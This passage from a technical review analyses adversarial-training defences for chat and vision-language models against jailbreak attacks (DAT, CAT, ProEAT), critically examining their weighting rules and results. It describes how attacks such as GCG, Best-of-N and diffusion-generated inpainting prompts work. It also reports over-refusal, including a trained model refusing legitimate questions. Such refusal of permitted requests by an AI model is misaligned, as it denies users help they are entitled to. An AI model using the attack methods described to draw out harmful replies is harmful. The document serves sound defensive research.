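
| Training | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Average ASR | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% | 79 |
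| Word substitutions (three methods) | 92.59–92.70% | 89.15–90.04% | 49.2–59.5% | 1,494–1,601 |
| Embedding-space, correct label | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% | 158 |
| Embedding-space, own prediction | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% | 163 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% | 211 |

Embedding-space training gave the best accuracy on Yelp, which the models had not trained on, but made them easier to attack than ordinary BERT. The variant that penalises changes in the model's own prediction, as ALUM does, had the highest attack success rate. So the 2020 and 2022 results agree fairly well on ordinary accuracy but differ on robustness, which they tested differently. The accuracy gains in fine-tuning are small, at 0.31 points on IMDB. In this setting the two objectives hardly compete on ordinary accuracy, so a dynamic rule has little conflict to correct.

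The competition is clearer with stronger attacks. One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pre-training. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that adversarial training makes forgetting worse because altered inputs look less like pre-training text and training needs several times as many iterations. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB with a TRADES-type loss and measured how far its parameters moved from their pre-trained values. The distance kept growing during training and ended up larger when the adversarial weight β was larger.

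Their remedy, RIFT, adds a third term that preserves pre-trained features. It takes a batch of examples with the same label and computes the fine-tuned model's features for an attacked example. Those features must then pick out, from the whole batch, the original model's features for the unaltered version of that example. Comparing only examples with the same label leaves the classes free to move apart, which classification requires. The results for BERT on IMDB, under two word-substitution attacks called Genetic and PWWS, were:

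| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under Genetic | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial | 74.6% or 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial, parameters pulled towards pre-trained values | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial, some parameters reset at random (Mixout) | 77.8% | 75.4% | 68.8% |
| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |

Dong and colleagues give two figures for the ordinary accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning. The higher one is more plausible, since an attack cannot raise accuracy on the same examples and the model scored 74.8% under the Genetic attack, though on a sample of 1,000 reviews. If the higher figure is right, RIFT improved ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. Its gains under attack were larger, at 2.4 and 1.8 points, and keeping the parameters themselves near their old values did not reliably help.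 These results support the idea that adversarial training loses useful features, but not that forgetting explains most of the drop in ordinary accuracy, because RIFT was still about 15 points less accurate on ordinary reviews than the ordinary model. Dong and colleagues set β to 10 because that gave the best accuracy under attack, and a smaller β might have preserved more ordinary accuracy.

A changing weight could limit the drift by reducing β once robustness stops improving, but it could not protect abilities that the normal loss never measures. A normal loss on film reviews, for example, does not measure translation, however large its weight. Protecting such abilities requires another term, like RIFT's, or a limit on which parameters may change. Sun and colleagues keep the weights of the normal and adversarial losses at 1, score each parameter by the sum of its squared gradients, and update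 only the parameters with high scores.

RIFT's extra term also needs its own weight. The best value was 0.1 on IMDB and 0.7 on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Higher values reduced accuracy under attack on both datasets.

### Robustness to the trained attack on new prompts

Adversarial training can overfit, so that a chat model learns to refuse the harmful requests it trained on but not similar ones. The risk is high because the sets of harmful requests are small, often a hundred or so, while the ordinary data contains many thousands of conversations.

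Hu and colleagues measured how much the variety of harmful prompts matters. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from a harmful reply and works back to prompts that might produce it. It does this with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text without having to write from left to right.

1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model holds a harmful reply fixed and generates 1,000 prompts to go before it.
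2. The researchers try every prompt on the chat model that they are about to train. A judge model scores the replies for harmfulness, and the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour go into the training set.
3. Training then proceeds much as in CAT, with an embedding-space attack on each prompt. The normal loss is a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations, and there are no cut-offs.

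To test the result, they attacked the model with prompts from the same kind of generator, aimed at a separate list of 100 behaviours. They call this the inpainting attack. Against Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 54% of the behaviours after training with one prompt per behaviour, and on 22% after training with 16. With 16, the model still answered about as many harmless requests as before.

The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered as well as their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, a higher rate than after training on one strong prompt at a matched level of compliance with harmless requests.

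The adversarial loss on the training set falls whether the model has learned to resist attacks in general or memorised the training examples. A weighting rule based on this loss could usefully reduce the adversarial weight once the training attacks stop working, to avoid further memorisation. But it could also reduce the weight too early, while new adversarial prompts still succeed half the time. The rule would need to use the loss on held-out prompts to distinguish these cases.

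### Robustness to new kinds of attack

A model that resists one attack may not resist a similar one. In the IMDB experiments of Altinisik and colleagues, training on the word substitutions of the A2T attack reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 51.1%, but raised that of TextFooler, another attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, from 80.6% to 86.5%. Embedding-space training with the correct label widened the gap, lowering A2T's success rate to 43.0% and raising TextFooler's to 94.7%.

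In chat models, by contrast, embedding-space training often does help against attacks made of real tokens. Fu and Wang offer a theory of why, using in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They study a linear transformer, a simplified model without the usual non-linear steps, on linear regression. Each prompt contains N data points with their correct values, plus one query point whose value the model must predict. During training, the adversary may shift the embedding of each data point by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the last M data points themselves by up to ρ each, much as a suffix attack changes the end of a prompt. The expected worst-case error R of the trained model then satisfies

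$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the σ values are the singular values of the model's embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The bound shrinks as ε grows. If there are two singular values of 1 and the attack factor is close to 1, the fraction is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2. Practice against shifted embeddings therefore lowers a ceiling on the damage from altered inputs, which the model never met in training.

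The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model's parameters start from a special symmetric pattern.
- Training follows the gradient continuously, without separate steps.
- The embedding has no more dimensions than the input.
- Training minimises a simpler loss that is never smaller than the real adversarial loss.

Even if all of these conditions hold, a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error is smaller. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may change with ε.

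The theorem also has no separate normal loss, so there are no weights to choose. Its formula for the trained model still shows what can go wrong without a balance between normal and adversarial objectives. For a given embedding matrix, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. In regression, a model that always predicts zero is very hard to manipulate but useless, like a chat model that refuses every request.

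Fu and Wang used the bound to modify CAT, adding a penalty on uneven singular values. Vicuna-7B's utility rose from 36.66% under CAT to 65.13%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's utility, however, fell from 45.71% to 29.74%. These runs are weak evidence for the penalty because Fu and Wang also cut the adversarial weight from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could have restored much of Vicuna's utility.

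Hu and colleagues tested several chat-model defences on a wider set of attacks. Besides GCG, PAIR and inpainting, they included Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly garbled versions of a request, and a direct attack, which sends the plain request 1,000 times. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless look-alikes answered |
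|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT (token and embedding attacks) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's lead in the "any attack" column comes almost entirely from inpainting. DAT's training prompts came from the same process, whereas CAT, LAT and MixAT did not train on this kind of attack. On the other four attacks, DAT and CAT did about equally well on this model. DAT had a clearer advantage on Qwen2.5-14B, where PAIR's success rate was 14% against CAT and 0% against DAT, and Best-of-N's was 11% and 2%. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with past-tense and translated requests, but neither is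 among the five attacks. A fair test of a weighting rule also needs attacks held out of training, since a model may resist familiar attacks better than new ones.

The embedding-space attack still matters. Without it, in the row for diffusion prompts alone, Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time. If training includes several attacks, each with its own loss, dynamic weights could stop one from dominating the others, but they can't adjust for an attack that contributes no loss.

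### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The last column of the table gives the share of requests that each model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that an over-cautious model might refuse because they sound dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?" The original Llama-3-8B answered about two thirds of them, and CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT each lowered that share by about 20 points. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.8% to 54.4% under CAT, 46.4% under DAT and 38.8% under MixAT.

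Standard knowledge tests missed this almost completely. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 63.8% before CAT and 63.7% after it.

Every harmful training example in CAT trains the model to give the same stock refusal. More weight on the normal loss can counter any resulting over-refusal only if the normal data include harmless requests that sound dangerous. DAT's KL penalty rewards agreement with the original model, so at best it keeps over-refusal at that model's level.

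Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the normal data would give the weights a relevant signal to respond to, but it would also make the test harder to interpret. Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects the model's internal representations of harmful content, answered 67.2% of the XSTest questions, slightly more than the original Llama. Hu and colleagues point out that its training data included XSTest, so the score probably reflects memorisation of the questions.

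### When the missing prompts are the problem

Hu and colleagues trace the remaining failures of adversarial training to two sources. Training may search too weakly for the worst alteration of each prompt, or it may use prompts that cover too little of what people could write. They think that earlier methods dealt with the search and neglected coverage. Their theorem concerns coverage. Let M be the largest size that the adversarial loss can reach, and let ε now be the average distance between the true distribution of prompts that go with a harmful reply and the diffusion model's version of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

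$$|R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2M\epsilon,$$

where the two R values are the average adversarial loss over each distribution. With ε = 0.1, the loss on the diffusion model's prompts is within 0.2M of the loss on real ones.

The theorem supports the approach in principle more than it supports the trained models. Nobody has measured ε. The bound covers the diffusion model's full output, whereas training used 1,600 prompts that the researchers filtered for effectiveness. The bound also requires a bounded loss, but the toward and away terms are unbounded without the cut-offs. The experiments with one and 16 prompts are better evidence that coverage matters.

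An older result is consistent with this. In a comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, back-translation had the lowest average ASR of any training method on IMDB and barely reduced accuracy. It translates each review into another language and back before training starts, and uses no attack. On their smaller dataset, it only matched the word-substitution methods. They suggest this may be because IMDB's longer texts yield more varied rewrites.

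Dynamic weighting cannot fix gaps in the training data's coverage, because every training step is a weighted sum of gradients from examples in the data, and new weights only combine those gradients differently. For example, if a model has three parameters and its training examples have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no weighting of them moves the third parameter. If a missing prompt would have the gradient (0.2, 0.1, 0.9), then for a small step of a given length, the best weighting lowers the loss on that prompt by only 24% as much as training on it would. The limit is less strict in practice, because real models share features between prompts and the embedding-space attack adds gradient directions of its own. Even so, changing the weights only shifts emphasis among the prompts already in the data.

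Weighting still determines how much usefulness the model loses in exchange for the extra coverage. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps, and plotted resistance to inpainting against the share of XSTest questions answered. DAT's better prompts put it ahead of CAT and MixAT along the whole curve, and the weight determined where on that curve the model fell. Even at settings where DAT answered almost as many questions as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods.

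Their training settings hint at the same division of labour. On Llama-3-8B, DAT and CAT both answered 46.4% of the XSTest questions, but DAT's utility weight was 0.45 and CAT's was 0.25, although the main text says the settings were tuned on CAT and transferred to DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, both had a utility weight of 0.25, and DAT answered 8 percentage points fewer. More coverage may need more weight on the normal objective to keep over-refusal from rising. This evidence is only suggestive, because the runs also differed in learning rate and batch size on Llama and in the number of attack steps on Qwen. The weights were constant within each run, so a dynamic rule would have to improve on a well-chosen constant weight for the same prompts.

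## How does weighting by the running size of each loss work?

One way to avoid choosing a constant weight is to compute the weights from the losses. The method keeps a running average of the normal loss and another of the adversarial loss, and weights each objective in proportion to its average, so the objective with the larger average loss gets the larger weight. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

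The method was called ProEAT in March 2025 and renamed E²AT in a January 2026 revision. The formulas and results below come from the 2025 version, and figures in the revision may differ. *Image-Text Jailbreak*, an entry in the software vendor Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, summarises the renamed paper. It lists the same three models and moving-average weighting, but no independent reproduction.

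Lu and colleagues present ProEAT as the first adversarial training method designed to protect such models from jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to draw out harmful replies. That claim is doubtful, since Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) had posted another adversarial training method, SafeMLLM, a month earlier in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*.

### What ProEAT trains

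These models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the reply. An attacker can alter the image, the text or both.

ProEAT first trains the projector. A search looks for the image change, limited to 8/255 of each pixel's range, that moves the projector's output furthest from its output on the original image. Training then reduces that distance. This stage trains only for stable image features and doesn't involve refusals.

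The projector and the language model then train together on two losses:

$$L_a = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid \text{altered image, altered text}), \qquad L_n = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{original image, original text})$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the image through repeated small gradient steps that make a harmful reply more likely, and GCG searches for a text suffix with the same effect. The adversarial data consist of 520 harmful requests, each paired with an altered ImageNet photograph. The normal data come from each model's original training set, such as 80,000 instructions for LLaVA.

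This adversarial loss is an ordinary cross-entropy on the refusal, without the "away" term in CAT's loss. It therefore can't fall below zero, which the weighting rule depends on.

### From losses to weights

At each step, ProEAT runs both searches, computes the two losses and updates a moving average M of each:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)L_t$$

The momentum β is a number between 0 and 1. A β of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new loss, which smooths out the differences between batches. Each weight is that loss's share of the two averages:

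$$w_n = \frac{M_n}{M_n + M_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{M_a}{M_n + M_a}$$

Suppose the normal loss has been steady at 1.2 and the adversarial loss at 3.6. The averages add up to 4.8, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The model then learns to refuse, and the adversarial loss drops to 0.3 while the normal loss stays put. The weights now head for 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, but the old average holds them back. With β = 0.9, they move like this:

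| Steps after the drop | Average adversarial loss | Normal weight | Adversarial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

For the first 12 steps, the adversarial objective keeps the larger weight even though its loss is a quarter of the normal loss. With β = 0.99, this lasts about 130 steps. Lu and colleagues give no value for β in their main text.

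The lag is much shorter when the adversarial loss rises. If it jumps from 0.3 back to 3.6, the weights are equal again after about three steps. The average moves by 0.33 on the first step in both cases, but that more than doubles an average of 0.3 and cuts an average of 3.6 by only 9%. An occasional strong attack therefore raises the weight on the adversarial objective quickly, and the weight falls back slowly.

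The published algorithm is ambiguous about how often it updates the loss weights. Its loop runs once per epoch, but the text describes L_t as the loss at the current step. Per-step updates are the more plausible reading, because a run of one to three epochs would otherwise change the loss weights only one to three times.

ProEAT then keeps the weights between W_min and W_max and makes them add up to 1. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, the weights in the example would start at 0.3 and 0.7 and end at 0.7 and 0.3. Whenever a weight sits at a bound, the method is the same as mixing with fixed weights, so tight bounds would leave little room for the weights to change. The main text does not give the bounds either. ProEAT also adds a loss term that involves a reference model.

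Lu and colleagues say that the mechanism streamlines tuning. But two weights that add up to 1 require choosing only one number, and the rule replaces it with four: a momentum, two bounds and a coefficient for the reference term. These may be easier to set than the weight, since a poor momentum probably does less damage than a poor weight, but the paper does not test this.

### The function that the rule minimises

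The changing weights suggest that the goal of training changes too. It mostly does not. Suppose the averages keep up with the current losses, so that M_n = L_n and M_a = L_a, and leave the bounds aside. The gradient of ½L² is L∇L, so the combined gradient is

$$w_n\nabla L_n + w_a\nabla L_a \;=\; \frac{L_n\nabla L_n + L_a\nabla L_a}{L_n + L_a} \;=\; \frac{1}{L_n+L_a}\,\nabla\Big[\tfrac12 L_n^2 + \tfrac12 L_a^2\Big].$$

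The fraction in front is positive, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. Training descends half the sum of the squared losses, and that function stays the same throughout. In the example, its value falls from 7.2 to 0.765 when the adversarial loss drops.

If each possible model is plotted as a point, with its normal loss on one axis and its adversarial loss on the other, the sum of squares is the squared distance from the corner where both losses are zero. Minimising it means finding the attainable point nearest that corner. For example, one model might have losses of 1.0 and 1.0, and another a normal loss of 0.2 and an adversarial loss of 1.7. An equal fixed mixture ranks the second model higher, because its losses add up to 1.9 rather than 2.0. The sum of squares ranks the first higher, at 2.0 against 2.93. The rule therefore favours balance between the two numbers,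 whatever they measure. Rules that divide each loss by its own size instead give more weight to the smaller loss.

If training converges, the weights converge too, say to 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted gradients then cancel, as they would at the same point under constant weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the dynamic run ends at a stationary point of that fixed mixture. The rule may still be useful because it finds those constants without a search or takes a better path to them. It can also reach some compromises that fixed weights would miss. Where the trade-off curve bulges away from the point where both losses are zero, a fixed mixture tends to move towards one end of the curve, while minimizing the sum of squared losses can settle in the middle if the bulge is mild.

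Momentum delays changes in the weights but does not change the values they settle at, because the running averages catch up once the losses are steady. Fine-tuning often stops well before then. ProEAT trains for one to three epochs, so the lag and the starting values could matter more in practice than the function in the brackets. A weaker adversarial search also underestimates the adversarial loss, which lowers its weight.

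The derivation treats the weights as constants within each step, as such rules normally do. If an implementation mistakenly differentiated through the weights as well, training could push the normal loss up. For example, when the running averages equal the current losses, 1.2 for normal and 3.6 for adversarial, the normal gradient would get a coefficient of −0.125. Raising the smaller loss shifts weight away from the larger one, which lowers the weighted total without improving the model. A momentum of 0.9 would hide most of the problem, since each new loss then affects the average only slightly.

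### The reference term

ProEAT adds a third term to the weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\big[w_n(L_n - L_n^{\text{ref}}) + w_a(L_a - L_a^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

L_n^ref and L_a^ref are the losses of a reference model on the same examples, and α sets the strength of the term. Lu and colleagues want it to keep the trained model's behaviour consistent with the reference model's. If the reference model is frozen, the term cannot do this. The reference losses do not depend on the parameters θ, so they disappear from the gradient, which leaves

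$$\nabla(L_{\text{total}}) = (1+\alpha)\,\big(w_n\nabla L_n + w_a\nabla L_a\big).$$

With α = 0.1, every gradient is 10% longer but points in the same direction. As with a larger penalty weight in TRADES, this acts like a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent. Under Adam it has almost no effect.

The main text of the 2025 paper does not state whether the reference model is frozen. The result holds for any reference model that this loss does not train, whether it is frozen or a copy that trails behind the current model. It fails only if the reference shares trainable parameters with the model or if the gradient flows through the weights.

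Subtracting a reference loss changes the logged loss but little else about training. A penalty that compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's, like the KL term in DAT, does what the reference term is supposed to do, because its gradient depends on which replies the original model would have given.

### When the rule misbehaves

The rule uses the size of a loss as a measure of how much work remains. This fails most simply when the two losses are on different scales. Suppose that both the refusal and the ordinary answer have a loss of 0.5 per token. If the code averages over tokens in both cases, the weights are equal. If it sums over the eight tokens of the refusal but averages over the ordinary answer, the adversarial loss becomes 4 and its weight rises to 0.89. The adversarial objective then counts 64 times as much relative to the normal one, because its relative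 weight and its gradient are both eight times as large. Under fixed weights, it would count eight times as much.

Losses also differ in how low they can go. An ordinary question has many good answers, so even an excellent model gives each one a modest probability, and the loss stays well above zero. The loss on a refusal that always uses the same words can fall almost to zero. The part of a loss that training cannot remove contributes no gradient, but it still increases that loss's weight.

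Under the sum of squares, the two-parameter toy model settles at (0, 1.5), the same point as with equal weights, and each loss there is 2.125. Adding a constant 2 to the normal loss doesn't change what the model can learn, and with a fixed mixture it would still settle at the same point. Under the dynamic rule, however, it settles at about (0.27, 1.43), with weights of 0.57 on the normal loss and 0.43 on the adversarial loss, and the adversarial loss rises to 2.74. The normal loss on real dialogue data also includes an amount that training can't remove, and nobody knows its size in advance.

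Stock refusals cause a related problem. Once the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.99, the adversarial loss per token is 0.01. With a normal loss of 1.2, the adversarial weight falls to 0.008, about 60 times smaller than in an equal mixture, and the gradient of the adversarial loss has shrunk too. Only the lower bound on the weight keeps the adversarial objective active. If the model has only memorised 520 requests and one refusal sentence, the weight has fallen too early.

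That extra weight does not necessarily protect usefulness either. Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA once with a stock refusal and once with varied refusals written by GPT-4:

| Refusals in training | Average ASR | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence | 0.8% | 50.5% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 5.4% | 57.7% |

Before any defence, LLaVA scored 54.5% on the same ordinary tasks. The stock refusal is easy to learn, so the rule should have moved weight to the normal loss early on. Accuracy still ended four points below the starting level, and Lu and colleagues report that the model gave the stock refusal to legitimate questions. They do not report the weights over time, so the shift may never have happened. A likelier explanation is that the normal data contained few requests of the kind the model wrongly refused.

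Negative losses break the rule outright. ProEAT's losses cannot be negative, but the adversarial loss in CAT can, because of its away term. Here is what the formula does with a normal loss of 1.2 and a falling adversarial loss, assuming bounds of 0.1 and 0.9:

| Adversarial loss | Normal weight by the formula | Adversarial weight by the formula | Weights after the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
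| −0.6 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| −1.2 | Division by zero | Division by zero | None |
| −3.0 | −0.67 | 1.67 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

As the harmful reply becomes less likely, the normal objective first gains weight and then suddenly loses nearly all of it. From there, training would mostly push the adversarial loss further down, which keeps the weights where they are. The bounds hide the fault by turning nonsensical weights into plausible ones. CAT's cut-offs would not prevent this, because the cut-off on the away term takes effect only at −5 or below. Using ProEAT's rule there would require computing the shares from something that stays positive.

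### Results on three models

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bunny-1.0-4B and mPLUG-Owl2 (8.2 billion parameters). They tested robustness on JailBreakV-28K, which contains 28,000 jailbreak attempts in five categories. Three categories reuse text attacks designed for language models (logic tricks, persuasion and templates). The other two use images, including FigStep, which writes the harmful request as text in the image. They used a LLaVA-based judge model to identify harmful replies. They measured accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary questions about images.

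| Defence | LLaVA ASR | LLaVA accuracy | Bunny ASR | Bunny accuracy | mPLUG-Owl2 ASR | mPLUG-Owl2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 54.5% | 26.6% | 55.4% | 43.4% | 65.0% |
| RobustVLM | 43.8% | 50.8% | 26.6% | 50.1% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| PAT | 34.6% | 60.7% | 20.8% | 55.2% | 34.6% | 67.0% |
| BlueSuffix | 20.2% | 49.1% | 13.2% | 50.4% | 22.6% | 59.9% |
| VLGuard | 11.2% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
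| ProEAT | 5.4% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 54.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |

RobustVLM trains the vision encoder against altered images, PAT optimises text to put before each prompt, BlueSuffix cleans the inputs, and VLGuard fine-tunes on curated safe and unsafe questions. The ASR figure is the plain average of the five categories, although the paper calls it "weighted".

ProEAT had the lowest ASR on all three models. Its accuracy fell slightly on Bunny and by 3.5 points on mPLUG-Owl2, and rose on LLaVA. The average margin over existing defences given in the abstract is 34%, which matches the average gap to the undefended models, 34.3 points. ProEAT's ASR is on average 14.5 points lower than BlueSuffix's, and 5.8 points lower than VLGuard's on LLaVA.

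VLGuard is the closest competitor to ProEAT. On MM-SafetyBench, which hides harmful keywords in generated images across 13 subjects, ProEAT cut LLaVA's average attack success rate from 29% to 1%, and VLGuard cut it to 0%. Lu and colleagues say that VLGuard compromises the model's original abilities, but they give no accuracy figure for it.

The jailbreaks in these collections were not aimed at the finished ProEAT models. A smaller test was. Three adaptive attacks, each with 100 attempts on LLaVA, succeeded as follows:

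| Attack | Original LLaVA | After ProEAT |
|---|---|---|
| BAP (image and text) | 68% | 2% |
| GCG (suffix) | 98% | 8% |
| AutoDAN (automatically written prompts) | 100% | 8% |

This is better evidence of robustness than the fixed collection, although GCG also supplied the training attacks.

The Bunny result needs a correction. Lu and colleagues also report how the model changed over three epochs:

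| Epoch | Average ASR | FigStep ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 17% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0% | 51.3% |

The headline result combines the accuracy from epoch 1 with the attack results from epoch 2 or 3, and no single model in this table has both. After one epoch, Bunny had lost 0.7 points of accuracy, and FigStep still worked on about one attempt in six. After two epochs, the attacks almost never worked, but Bunny had lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Either result is good, but the main table overstates them by combining the best of each.

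LLaVA's figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports the same accuracy, 57.7%, in three places, but the FigStep ASR is 18% in the main results, 4% in a test of attack sizes and 7% in a comparison of training attacks. The ASR for the other image attack, which uses pictures related to the request, is 0%, 16% and 27% respectively. Different training stages or test samples could explain this, but the paper does not give either as the reason.

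These comparisons all test ProEAT's projector training, joint attacks, GPT-4 refusals and adaptive weights together. Lu and colleagues cite the main results as evidence that the adaptive weighting "plays a crucial role" in preserving performance. But none of the rival defences is ProEAT with constant weights, so those results cannot separate the effect of the weighting from that of the other components.

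### The ablation without weight updates

One experiment does bear on the weights. Lu and colleagues trained Bunny for a single epoch in several configurations, removing or changing one part at a time:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Persuasion ASR | FigStep ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 PGD steps, 10 GCG steps | 54.7% | 8% | 23% | 7% |
| No weight updates | 52.3% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| No projector training | 53.3% | 8% | 32% | 9% |
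| 10 PGD steps, 50 GCG steps | 48.6% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 PGD steps, no GCG | 51.3% | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| No PGD, 10 GCG steps | 49.6% | 23% | 14% | 27% |

The top row is almost certainly the full method, though no row is labeled that way. Lu and colleagues call this configuration the best, and its accuracy matches Bunny's after one epoch and in the main results. Their setup description gives 20 GCG steps and a PGD "step size of 10", which looks like the same two numbers swapped.

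Removing the weight updates lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and slightly lowered the average ASR, from 7.0% to 5.8% before rounding. So the updates did not make the model more robust here. If anything, they made it slightly less robust and slightly more useful.

The robustness difference between the two rows is too small to interpret. All the persuasion rates in the table are multiples of 1/13 (1/13 is 8%, 2/13 is 15% and 3/13 is 23%), and all the FigStep rates are multiples of 1/22. A larger sample is unlikely to produce such numbers in every row by accident, so the ablation probably used about 13 persuasion attempts and 22 FigStep attempts, out of a collection of 28,000. If a single persuasion attempt were judged differently, the average ASR would move by 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between the two rows.

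Even the large gap on FigStep, 23% with updates and 5% without, would be five successful attacks versus one. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least that large would still occur about 19% of the time.

The accuracy difference is more interesting, but the evidence for it is also weak. If accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points with 1,000 independent questions per model, nearly as large as the difference. With 100 questions, it would be 7 points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error somewhat, but the estimate still omits variation between training runs, and Lu and colleagues report one run per configuration.

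Their other experiments suggest that this randomness is considerable. When they trained LLaVA against image changes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, its accuracy was 52.9%, 57.7% and 52.4%. There is no obvious reason why a medium-sized attack should raise ordinary accuracy by five points when a weaker one and a stronger one do not. Chance variation between runs is at least as good an explanation, and that variation would be twice the effect of the weights in the ablation. The choice of refusals also mattered more on LLaVA, at 7.2 points.

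Even if the 2.4-point difference is real, a larger constant weight on the normal loss would also be expected to produce the dynamic run's higher accuracy and slightly higher ASR. Lu and colleagues do not say which constant weights they used in the run without updates, and they tried no others.

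## Can the weights follow learning speed, gradient size or gradient conflict?

ProEAT's rule uses only the current size of each loss. Other rules use how fast each loss falls, the size of its gradient, the estimated noise in each objective, or the angle between the two gradients. Most of these rules come from multi-task learning in computer vision, where one network learns several tasks at once, such as naming the objects in a photograph and estimating their distance.

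One example can illustrate all of them. During an epoch, the normal loss falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the adversarial loss from 6.0 to 3.6. The normal gradient is then (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (−4, 3), as in the earlier example of effective weights. Their lengths are 1 and 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they conflict strongly. Weighting in proportion to the final losses would give the normal objective a weight of 0.25 and the adversarial objective 0.75.

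### Learning speed

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, give more weight to whichever objective is improving more slowly. They divide each loss by its value one epoch earlier and compare the two ratios:

$$r_n = \frac{L_n(t)}{L_n(t-1)}, \qquad w_n = 2\,w_n^0\,\frac{e^{r_n/T}}{e^{r_n/T}+e^{r_a/T}},$$

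with the same formula for the adversarial weight. The starting weights w⁰ are hand-set, at 1.0 for the normal loss and 1.5 for the adversarial one. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights react, and a very high T keeps them at their starting values.

In the example the ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, so the normal loss is falling more slowly. If both starting weights are 1 and T is 1, the new weights are 1.10 and 0.90. With the starting weights of Jia and colleagues, they are 1.10 and 1.35.

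The formula keeps these changes small. As long as neither loss rises, both ratios lie between 0 and 1, and at T = 1 each weight stays between 0.54 and 1.46 times its starting value. Late in training, when losses barely move, the ratios might be 0.98 and 0.95, which shifts each weight by only 1.5%. The rule therefore adjusts a hand-set mixture more than it replaces one.

Multiplying a loss by ten leaves its ratio unchanged, so this rule avoids the scale problem of loss-proportional weights. But the multiplication also makes the loss's gradient ten times longer, and the weights don't correct for this. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of vision methods, makes this point and concludes that developers must balance the sizes of the losses beforehand.

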